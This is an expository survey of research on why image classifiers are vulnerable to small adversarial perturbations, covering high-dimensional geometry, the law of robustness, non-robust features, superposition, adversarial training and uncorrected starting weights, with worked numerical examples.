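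Shafahi and colleagues also show that adding inputs does not by itself make fragility harder to avoid. Suppose each pixel of a handwritten digit becomes a block of $b$ by $b$ identical pixels. A classifier for the original digits also works on the enlarged ones if it first averages each block, and a classifier for the enlarged digits works on the originals if they are enlarged first. The most robust possible classifiers at the two sizes are therefore equally robust relative to the Euclidean length of the image. That length and the length of the smallest change that fools the classifier both grow by a factor of $b$.

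Shafahi and colleagues found that, with ordinary training, networks for enlarged digits were more fragile than networks for the original digits. With adversarial training, the length of the change needed to fool a network doubled each time the image's edge doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best classifier. They also compared 56-by-56-pixel digits, which have 3,136 inputs, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Networks for the photographs were far more fragile, with or without adversarial training. The researchers conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than its dimension.

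### Classes that occupy almost no volume

Gilmer and colleagues found evidence that handwritten digits do not behave like their spheres. They constructed a hypothetical error region that contains 1% of the digits, yet the average distance from a digit to the region is 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3, about five times closer than the geometry of the data required.

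Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove a condition that data must meet for a robust classifier to exist. If a classifier withstands every change of Euclidean length $r$ on all but a share $\delta$ of examples, then at least one class must have a share of at least $1-\delta$ of its examples in a region whose volume is at most a constant times $e^{-dr}$. They call such a class "concentrated", but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it "localized", which avoids confusion with concentration of measure.

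The proof removes every point within $r$ of the edge of a class's region, since those points are not safe. In high dimensions, this removes almost all of the region's volume. For example, reducing a ball's radius from 1 to 0.99 in 3,072 dimensions leaves about four parts in 100 trillion of its volume. A class can therefore be safe only if nearly all its examples lie in the small part that remains.

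Localization in this sense is necessary for a robust classifier but not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if the classes occupy small regions that are also well separated. This classifier assigns each class its own region plus a margin of width $r$. In one of their examples, the first class lies within 0.1 of a single point on a high-dimensional sphere and clusters towards that point, while the second spreads over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary separates them robustly. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not guarantee fragility here because the first class has no upper bound on its density.

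Pal and colleagues suggest that natural images are localized, citing people's ability to recognise them despite small changes. This evidence is indirect, and their theorem on separated classes gives no general way to find the robust classifier.

### The same images at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested real images for localization and fragility. They used three datasets: VegSeed, with 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with 15,000 photographs of 30 foods; and ResynthDB, with 17,411 AI-generated images that a classifier must trace to one of ten generators. They shrank every image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per edge, which gives between 12,288 and 480,000 inputs per image. Unlike enlarging small images, shrinking large ones keeps real detail at the higher resolutions.

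To measure localization, they enclosed all images of a class in a box aligned with the directions in which the class varies most. They computed $\lambda = -\ln(\text{volume})/d$, so the geometric mean of the box's side lengths is $e^{-\lambda}$. This method needs more images than inputs, so they used images of 32 to 96 pixels per edge and created at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals.

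As resolution increased from 32 to 96 pixels, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for VegSeed, from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB. For VegSeed, the average side of the box shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. Even at 32 pixels, the guarantee of Shafahi and colleagues would apply only to changes with a Euclidean length of about 28 or more, which is greater than the typical distance between two random points in the cube.

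The increase in $\lambda$ is less certain than the localization. A 96×96 color image has 27,648 inputs, so some boxes are fitted to barely more images than there are dimensions, and most of those images are altered copies. A box fitted to so few points is likely to be too thin in many directions. The measurements also do not show whether the classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist.

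For the attacks, the study trained 192 networks, one for each combination of four architectures, four defence settings, three datasets and four resolutions. The architectures were MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a pretrained image encoder. The defence settings were no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the inputs and noise removal from the inputs. The attack followed the gradient until the network's answer changed.

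The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) change per colour value, as a percentage of its range, that was enough to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The values are calculated from the study's mean squared errors. The last two columns compare targeted attacks, which must produce a chosen wrong answer, with untargeted attacks, which can produce any wrong answer.

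| Dataset | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels | Targeted ÷ untargeted change, 64 pixels | Targeted ÷ untargeted change, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.86% | 0.66% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Food-30 | 1.8% | 1.2% | 0.93% | 0.75% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| ResynthDB | 0.84% | 0.61% | 0.25% | 0.18% | 1.9 | 2.0 |

At higher resolution, attacks succeeded with a smaller change per pixel on all three datasets, even though the classes were strongly localized. The total Euclidean length of the change rose, for example from about 2.0 to 5.2 on Food-30, but it would have had to rise 6.25-fold to keep the change per pixel constant. Adversarial training gave the most robust network in every case except ResynthDB at 400 pixels, but robustness still fell as resolution increased.

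At 64 pixels, targeted attacks needed changes about twice as large as untargeted ones, averaged over the target classes, and about 2.3 to 2.5 times as large for the hardest target. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that for evenly spread data, choosing the target adds at most a fixed Euclidean length if every class covers some minimum share of the cube. With a minimum share of one thirtieth, this limit is about 1 in any dimension, so the added length matters less as images grow. The ratio of targeted to untargeted change did fall with image size on VegSeed and Food-30, but not on ResynthDB. Because the proof assumes evenly spread data, it cannot fully explain the results on localized images.

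The study does not establish whether the decline comes from geometry, the data or the networks, but the number of inputs to the network cannot be the whole explanation. The CLIP models resize every image to 224 pixels per edge, so their encoder always receives the same number of inputs. Without a defence, the mean squared change needed to fool them still fell by a factor of 6.5 to 26 as image size rose from 64 to 400 pixels.

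The images do not make the decline unavoidable either. A network for 256-pixel images could average each 4-by-4 block and pass the result to a 64-pixel classifier. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so this network would be about as hard to fool as the 64-pixel one. It would probably lose some accuracy, since the models in the study were typically less accurate at low resolution.

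Training can fail to find a robust network even when one exists. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) constructs data for which two networks with the same architecture both reach zero loss on the training and validation examples. One is stable, but tiny changes in almost any direction alter the other's answer on nearly half the examples. The two can have almost identical weights. The construction shows that low loss cannot guarantee stability, but it does not show how common the problem is, because it places examples directly on the unstable network's decision boundary.

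### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, connect fragility to the size of the network. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs. For $n$ training examples, $d$ inputs and $p$ parameters, their law states that

$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely the network fits the data. The law has three premises:

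- the parameters have bounded size, and the network's output changes smoothly with them;
- the inputs come from a distribution with concentration of measure, or a mixture of such distributions;
- the labels contain noise, and the network fits the training data more closely than the noise level.

The MNIST collection of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each, so $nd$ is about 47 million. Ignoring the omitted factors, a network with 60,000 parameters would have an $L$ of at least 28, and one with 47 million could have an $L$ of 1.

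This is because, by concentration of measure, a smooth function chosen before the labels are drawn has nearly the same output at almost every input. Its chance of matching $n$ random labels is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions, so $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$ for one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels.

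The law does not make fragility unavoidable. Bubeck and Sellke show that about $nd$ parameters are enough to fit suitable data smoothly, by placing a smooth bump at each training example. The law also does not guarantee that a large network will be smooth, since training may still find a steep function. It concerns the function's steepest slope anywhere, which may be far from real data. It does not apply if training stops before the network fits the noise.

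Bubeck and Sellke estimate that robust networks for ImageNet may need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 100 million to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. They call this comparison highly speculative, partly because it requires guessing the effective dimension of the images, which is probably much lower than the number of pixels.

The law also relies on the same kind of assumption about how the data spread as the inevitability theorems. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption and finds that a number of parameters proportional to $n$, rather than $nd$, may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) summarizes its lower bound on $L$ for general bounded data as being of order $n^{1/d}$. For MNIST this is about 1.01, so without the assumption, the bound hardly restricts a network with many inputs.

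## Inputs that predict well and are still fragile

The explanations so far trace fragility to geometry or to steep slopes that training leaves in place. A network can also be fragile because it relies on a faint pattern in the inputs that really predicts the label but that a tiny change can reverse. Ordinary training favors using such patterns despite their fragility.

### Useful features and robust features

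Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, use "feature" for any number computed from the inputs, such as how furry an image looks, and not only for a single input. They scale each feature $f$ to have mean 0 and variance 1, and write the two possible labels as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is useful if it is correlated with the label, meaning that the average of $y f(x)$ is above zero. It is robust if the correlation survives the worst-case perturbation $\delta$ of each example:

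$$\text{average of } \min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta) > 0.$$

A useful feature is non-robust if this second average is negative, so that small changes make the feature misleading. Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because both lower the loss.

### One reliable input and 10,000 weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) constructs a task in which the most accurate classifier has to be fragile. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ further inputs is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

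Suppose there are 10,000 weak inputs and $\eta$ is 0.03. The sign of a single weak input matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean as each input, $0.03y$, but a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when it differs from its mean by more than three standard deviations.

If every input can move by up to 0.06, shifting each weak input by that amount against the label changes the mean of their average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The same shift moves the first input only from 1 to 0.94, or from −1 to −0.94, so its sign stays the same.

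| Feature | Accuracy | Accuracy after the shift | Correlation with the label | Correlation after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| One weak input | 51.2% | 48.8% | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of 10,000 weak inputs | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.95 | −0.95 |

No classifier can use the average for accuracy and also use the first input for protection. In unaltered data, the first input is wrong in 5% of examples, and the weak inputs then point to the other label. A classifier with 99% accuracy can follow the first input in at most a fifth of these examples, because it is wrong each time it does. The attack makes the weak inputs of every example look as they would for the opposite label. The first input is still right in 95% of examples, but these now look like the 5% in which it was wrong. The classifier therefore follows the first input in at most a fifth of them,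 and gets at most 19% of the attacked examples right.

If the first input is right with probability $p$, a classifier with accuracy $1-\delta$ can be at most $\delta p/(1-p)$ accurate under attack. With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76% under attack, and one that is 95% accurate can reach at most 95%. More training data would not change these limits, because they follow from the data distribution.

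The required shift shrinks as the number of weak inputs grows. The average is accurate once $\eta$ is about $3/\sqrt{d}$, so with a million weak inputs a shift of 0.006 is enough. Small effects add up in the same way to make a linear neuron sensitive, but here the weights are correct.

Tsipras and colleagues also prove that the training method determines which solution a linear classifier finds. When $\eta$ is at least $4/\sqrt{d}$, ordinary training gives more than 99% accuracy on unaltered examples and less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives 95% on both. On real handwritten digits, they found that an ordinary linear classifier put weight even on pixels weakly correlated with the label, while an adversarially trained one ignored pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also gave a robust classifier, and adding less correlated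 pixels raised accuracy but reduced robustness.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the shifted inputs are not proper adversarial examples under its stricter definition. The objection has some merit. In the numerical example, when a typical example is shifted but its first input is still right, the opposite label is over three million times as likely among unaltered examples with the same values. The classifier's new answer is wrong only because someone altered the inputs. With photographs the error is clearer, since a person can look at the altered image and still see a dog.

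### Learning from images with the wrong labels

To find out whether real images contain useful but fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that appeared to have the wrong labels. They built the training set in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
3. Alter the image slightly so that the network assigns it to the target class. The change has a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, or about 0.9% of the pixel range per colour value.
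4. Label the altered image with the target class.

A picture that still looks like a dog might therefore carry the label "cat". The researchers then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

The experiment used two versions of the training set. In one, the target classes were chosen at random, so the visible content of an image was almost useless for predicting its label. In the other, a fixed rule gave every image of one class the same wrong label. The visible content then predicted the training labels perfectly, but a network that relied on it, for example by labeling everything that looks like a dog as a cat, would get almost every test image wrong.

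| Training set | Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on unaltered test images from a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target classes set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the perturbations contain patterns that also occur in ordinary images and predict those images' classes. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the second network would have learned those quirks and failed on ordinary images.

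This would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, since networks trained on similar data would tend to learn the same fragile patterns. In a test with five architectures, those that learned more from the fixed-rule images were also fooled more often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

In a further experiment, the researchers changed the training data to make networks more robust. For each training image, they took a randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both images in much the same way. They then gave the adjusted image the training image's label. This should preserve the features that the robust network uses and make all others uninformative. Ordinary training on the new images produced networks with good accuracy on both unaltered and adversarial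 test images. When the researchers built the images with an ordinary network instead, the resulting networks were accurate but had almost no robustness.

### Whether the perturbations carry real patterns

The perturbations could also contain faint traces of robust features, which would help a new network even if there were no fragile ones. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this by training a linear model on ten robust features alone. With random target classes, the model reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images, so robust features explain part of the 63.3%. With the fixed rule, it reached only 6.8%, worse than guessing. The 43.7% result is therefore better evidence for fragile features, even though it is lower.

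Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples carry no such patterns. He searched for changes that fooled one CIFAR-10 network but not ten others, which had the same architecture but different random starting weights. With changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, his method fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. A standard attack fooled the new network 52.1% of the time.

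He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment, giving each altered image the label of the next class in the list. A network trained on his images got only 2.5% of unaltered test images right. It had learned from the visible content instead, and gave 75.9% of the test images the label that the rule assigned to their class.

Even with the standard attack, the network in this experiment classified 23.7% of test images correctly and gave 40.4% the label from the rule, so it relied more on visible content than on the perturbations. When Nakkiran limited the Euclidean length of the changes instead, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. The type of feature a network relies on more can therefore depend on how the perturbations are made.

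Nakkiran also constructed a task without any fragile features. Each image is almost entirely black or white, with pixel values close to −1 or +1 and a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of only 0.01 per pixel then changed the network's answer on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

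*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replies that the original team had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing faults such as overfitting will not remove all fragility. It also treats Nakkiran's results as support for the team's explanation of transfer, since the perturbations that did not fool other networks also taught a new network nothing useful.

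Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, offered another interpretation. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes, to a test accuracy of 63.1%. He then used it to label the training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, wrongly labelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. He also used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothing, and a new network trained on those pictures and labels recognised 91% of real digits. He concluded that the labels had passed on information about the first network, a process called distillation.

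Engstrom and colleagues answered that distillation passes on features, and that the new network can do well on ordinary images only if those features are useful there. They also pointed to Nakkiran's altered images, whose labels matched the first network's answers as well. A new network trained on those images did not recover the first network's abilities, so agreement with the first network is not enough to explain the original result.

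### Patterns that only some training methods use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) set a stricter standard for usefulness by requiring a feature to help under several training methods, not just one. They made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by matching hidden-layer responses, as in the earlier experiment, and trained networks on each version in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three used no labels and trained networks to match altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden patches, or remove noise.

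Each network's score was the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on top of it, divided by the accuracy that the same method reached with ordinary images. The lowest score among the four methods was 0.79 for the robust version and 0.31 for the non-robust version. Adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same.

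These results limit the original claim but do not refute it, because a pattern can predict the labels of new images even if methods trained without labels do not learn it. Li and colleagues compare fragile features to a backdoor, a meaningless marker that someone plants in training images so that a network associates it with a class. Unlike a planted marker, however, the patterns in the relabelled training sets predict the classes of ordinary images.

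They also used AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, to retest the claim that data alone can make networks robust. When the attacks could change each colour value by up to 4/255, a network trained with labels on a robust version of CIFAR-10 classified only about 12% of test images correctly. Training on robust data therefore makes a network much less robust than adversarial training does.

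### Features that share directions inside a network

Another explanation is that fragility comes from how a network stores features. A layer with $n$ neurons has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another. If only a few features are active at a time, the layer can represent many more than $n$ features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Each active feature then slightly activates the features whose directions overlap with its own, and the network learns to suppress this interference.

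An attacker can make the interference large by activating many features at once. Suppose one feature's direction overlaps by 0.1 with those of 50 others. Raising one of the others by 0.1 raises the first feature by 0.01, but raising all 50 by that much raises it by 0.5. The attacker can repeat this at each layer.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this with small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was active. The networks became more vulnerable as superposition increased, except for a dip when paired features pointed in opposite directions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a more than threefold increase in vulnerability for changes one tenth the size of a typical input.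 Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability.

In larger networks, nobody can yet measure superposition directly or control it. Gorton and Lewis therefore used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained ImageNet networks than on an ordinary one, which suggests that the robust networks had less superposition. Images altered by a strong attack also activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage of a network as unaltered images did.

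The evidence from small networks is stronger because researchers controlled the superposition in them. Adversarial training would also produce the ImageNet result if it made the network discard fragile features, since fewer features would be easier to rebuild. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), which tested small models and image networks called vision transformers, concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but does not conclude that it is necessary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that a formula for attacking overlapping features does not establish that superposition is the source of vulnerability.

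The two explanations are compatible. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn from wrongly labelled adversarial images because the perturbations activate combinations of individually useful features. On this view, the features are real, but the perturbation activates them through overlaps that ordinary images rarely trigger. The fragility then comes from how the network stores features as well as from the data.

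### What adversarial training achieves and costs

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks. The table shows the most robust network in each of the leaderboard's four categories. The last column covers every network for which Bunzel found a published accuracy for exactly the same architecture with ordinary training.

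| Images and size limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary network | Average accuracy lost, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

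The comparison with the best ordinary network overstates how much accuracy adversarial training loses, because that network usually has a different architecture. Comparing networks with the same architecture is fairer, although the ordinary accuracies come from separate publications and not from matched training runs. When Bunzel made the comparison in July 2026, the newest network on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so the table omits any later progress. Between 2019 and 2024, the average accuracy of newly published robust networks on unaltered ImageNet images rose from 62.6% to 77.4%.

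Adversarial training also takes more computation because it requires new perturbations for each weight update. If finding them takes ten gradient steps, each update needs about eleven gradient calculations, compared with one in ordinary training. Tsipras and colleagues note that adversarial training may also need more training data. With few examples, however, it can improve accuracy on unaltered images, as it did for handwritten digits. The loss of accuracy appeared as the training set grew.

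The loss is consistent with networks giving up fragile features that help on unaltered images. Gorton and Lewis suggest instead that reducing superposition leaves the network room for fewer features. Neither explanation shows that the loss is unavoidable. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that standard image collections do not force a trade-off, because images from different classes are almost never close enough for a small change to confuse them. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a simple task in which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier and adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and robust. Part of the loss on real images may therefore come from current training methods.

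### When fragile reliance is spurious

An input's importance can be fragile without being spurious. In the task with 10,000 weak inputs, the inputs really do predict the label, so a classifier that ignored them would make more mistakes on unaltered data. By contrast, the network's sensitivity on Nakkiran's black and white images comes from fitting wrong labels and has no basis in the true relationship between images and labels.

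Importance scores for single inputs can miss this kind of justified reliance. Shuffling one of the 10,000 weak inputs typically changes their average by about 0.00014, while the average is usually about 0.03 from zero. The error therefore barely changes, and each weak input appears unimportant even though together they decide almost every answer.

A pattern is not spurious just because people cannot see it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, suggests that limits in human perception or cognition may cause people to miss features that help predict the labels of natural images.

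The unaltered test images come from the same collection as the training images, so high accuracy on them does not rule out reliance on spurious patterns. If photographs of one class had been compressed differently from the rest, the traces of compression would predict that class in both sets but fail on photographs from elsewhere, and a network's reliance on them would be spurious. The experiments with relabelled images show that fragile patterns carry over to new images from the same source, but they do not test other sources.

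The distinction affects whether a remedy lowers accuracy. Training a network not to rely on a pattern that really predicts the label can make it less accurate, as adversarial training does in the task with 10,000 weak inputs. For Nakkiran's black and white images, stopping training earlier was enough to prevent the sensitivity, and the network could still tell black from white.

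## Random starting weights that training never corrects

A network can also be sensitive to an input because training never changed the weights on it. Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. If changing a weight would not lower the loss on the training data, the weight keeps its random starting value, and the trained network responds to that input by chance.

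### Why some weights never move

A neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the inputs by its weights $w$, adds up the results and passes the sum through a function such as a ReLU. For one training example with inputs $x$, the gradient of the loss with respect to these weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = c\,x,$$

where $c$ is a single number that depends on the example's error, the later layers and whether the ReLU is on. Each step of gradient descent adds up such terms, so the total change in $w$ is a weighted sum of training inputs, however long the training and however deep the network. If an input is zero in every training example, its entry in that sum is zero, and its weight stays where it started.

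Training also leaves the starting weights uncorrected along off-data directions that involve several inputs. Suppose the model with two equal thermometer readings starts with weights 0.9 and −0.3. Because the readings are always equal, every training step changes both weights by the same amount. Training ends when the weights sum to 1, at 1.1 and −0.1, and their difference is still 1.2, as it was at the start. A different training seed would give different starting weights and therefore a different final difference.

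Enlarging images creates many such directions. When each pixel becomes a block of 64 identical copies, the images have no component along 63 of the 64 directions within each block, so training leaves the first-layer weights of a fully connected network at their starting values along those 63.

### Four hundred inputs that are always zero

For example, a linear neuron might have 1,000 inputs and random starting weights of variance 1/1,000. During training, 400 of the inputs are always zero, perhaps because their sensors aren't connected yet. These inputs are also zero in the test data, so their weights don't affect test accuracy.

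After deployment, the 400 inputs switch to random values of +1 or −1. The variance of their combined contribution is the sum of their squared weights, about 400/1,000 = 0.4, so its standard deviation is about 0.63. If the neuron classifies by the sign of its output, and that output is normally +1 or −1, about 6% of its answers reverse. If the inputs' signs instead all match the signs of their weights, or all oppose them, the contributions add up to 400 times the average absolute weight of 0.025, or about 10 in magnitude, which is enough to reverse any answer in the opposite direction.

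These inputs have spurious importance even though the training data contain no spurious correlation. Their slopes are typically about 0.03, so they appear relevant under a gradient score. Permutation importance on the training data does not reveal the problem, because these inputs are always zero there and shuffling them changes nothing.

### Too few examples to reach every direction

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the directions in which no learning occurs a "frozen subspace". They analyse a linear network that learns from examples labelled by another linear network with random weights. They split the input space into perpendicular directions according to how much the training inputs vary along each. Without noise in the labels, the gap between the learned weight and the true weight along one direction is

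$$(\text{true weight} - \text{starting weight})\,e^{-\lambda t/\tau},$$

where $t$ is the training time, $\tau$ depends on the learning rate and $\lambda$ measures how much the inputs vary along that direction. If $\lambda$ is zero, the gap never closes.

Training can leave part of the starting weights uncorrected even when every input varies. A set of 600 examples can span at most 600 directions, so with 1,000 inputs, training never changes the weights along at least 400 directions. New examples do vary along those directions, so the leftover starting weights raise the test error. Suppose the true weights have variance 1 and the labels are nearly free of noise. Advani and Saxe's formula then gives a test error of about 0.4 if the starting weights are zero and 0.8 if they also have variance 1. The error of 0.4 remains even when the weights start at zero, because the examples contain no information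 about the true weights along the directions they don't span.

When there are more training examples than input dimensions, this model has no frozen subspace, and the starting weights stop mattering if training runs long enough. Advani and Saxe find the same frozen directions in deep linear networks with one output.

### A proof for networks with ReLUs

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extend the argument to networks with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLUs. They assume that

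- the training examples lie in a flat subspace, which leaves $\ell$ of the $d$ input directions unused;
- the starting weights in the first layer are normally distributed with variance $1/d$;
- gradient descent changes only the first layer, without weight decay, while each output weight stays at $1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$.

At a point in the subspace where $k$ of the neurons are on, the part of the input gradient that lies in the unused directions then has a Euclidean length of at least

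$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}}$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$. For 1,000 inputs, 400 unused directions and half the neurons on, this is 0.32. The proof relies on the fact that the leftover weights played no part in training. They are still independent random numbers when training ends, and which neurons are on reveals nothing about them.

Melamed and colleagues prove separately that a change perpendicular to the subspace containing the data can alter the network's answer. The same direction works for every point in the subspace if the attacker adjusts the sign and length of the change for each point. Moving in this direction brings the input no closer to real examples of the other class, so the answer should not change.

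The second theorem requires $\ell$, the number of unused directions, to be at least $32(m-1)\ln(m^2d)$, which is more than 60,000 even for 100 hidden neurons. Its limit on the length of the change is loose. Suppose a network with 100 hidden neurons has 100,000 inputs of typical size 1, 90,000 unused directions and an output of 1. If 25 of the neurons are on and push towards the other class, the theorem guarantees a successful change of length 48 or less, which is 15% of the input's own length. If half of all the neurons are on, a length of about 2 could be enough, judging by the slope from the first theorem.

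In experiments that went beyond the assumptions of their proofs, Melamed and colleagues trained networks with two and five layers on seven points along a line in a plane, this time adjusting all the layers. The decision boundary ran close to the points, on either side of the line. With starting weights a third as large, or with a penalty on large weights, the boundary crossed the line almost at a right angle and stayed far from most points.

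They also trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits that they had projected onto 32 directions. Reducing the starting weights of the first layer made the networks harder to fool with changes perpendicular to the data and with unrestricted changes. It had almost no effect on how easily they were fooled by changes within the 32 directions, where training had already adjusted the weights.

### Sensitivity near the training data and away from it

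Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer ReLU network on MNIST 128 times and measured its sensitivity, the size of its Jacobian, along closed loops through the input space. The sensitivity dropped sharply near each image on loops through three training images, but it stayed uniform on random loops, which almost never pass near a digit.

This would be expected if training makes a network less sensitive only where there is data, but it does not test the effect of leftover starting weights. The Jacobian here is that of the class probabilities, which hardly change where a network is very confident, as it usually is on images it has fitted. Leftover weights would also add to the Jacobian at the training images themselves, since the Jacobian includes slopes in every direction.

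In very wide networks, starting weights can survive even in directions where the data vary. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) studies "lazy" training, in which the network is so wide that each neuron's weights barely move. The paper proves that a single gradient step of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the input's length can change such a network's answer, as in a random network. The theorem requires a width between $d^{2.4}$ and $e^{d^{0.24}}$, up to unspecified constants. With those constants set to 1, no width qualifies until $d$ reaches about 3 million.

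The experiments suggest that the rule holds more widely. Wang and colleagues trained networks to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, using images of 25 to 784 pixels. All the networks had test errors below 1%, and the change needed to fool them shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{d}$.

They then used adversarial training while limiting how far each neuron's weights could move. On 784-pixel images, with attacks that changed the image by 20% of its length, accuracy under attack fell quickly to zero when the limit was below about $25/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of neurons. When the limit was slightly higher, training could produce networks that withstood all the attacks. With 1,000 neurons, $25/\sqrt{m}$ is 0.79, less than 3% of the starting length of a neuron's weight vector, so a small movement in the right direction was enough on this easy task.

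### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

The simplest remedy for an input that is always zero in training is to delete it. For off-data directions in general, developers can use smaller starting weights. Melamed and colleagues prove that the gradient in these directions has a length of at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$, where $\beta$ is the standard deviation of the starting weights, so dividing those weights by 10 divides the limit by 10. To keep a deep network trainable, developers can shrink only the first layer's starting weights, as in the MNIST experiment.

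Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each training step. Where the data vary, the loss pushes useful weights back up. In off-data directions nothing opposes the decay, so after $T$ steps the leftover weights are

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^T$$

times their starting size, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is now the strength of the decay. A learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0001 give a shrinkage of 0.00001 per step. After 100,000 steps 37% of the leftover weight remains, and after 500,000 steps less than 1%.

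The table applies these remedies to the neuron with 400 inputs that were always zero in training.

| Training | Spread in output, random signs | Shift in output, worst-case signs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary starting weights, no decay | 0.63 | 10 |
| Starting weights divided by 10 | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| Decay of 0.00001 per step, 100,000 steps | 0.23 | 3.7 |
| Decay of 0.00001 per step, 500,000 steps | 0.004 | 0.07 |

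A short training run may therefore leave much of the problem in place even with weight decay. Developers also tend to lower the learning rate during training, which weakens the decay. If the rate falls steadily to zero over 100,000 steps, 61% of the leftover weight remains, compared with 37% at a constant rate.

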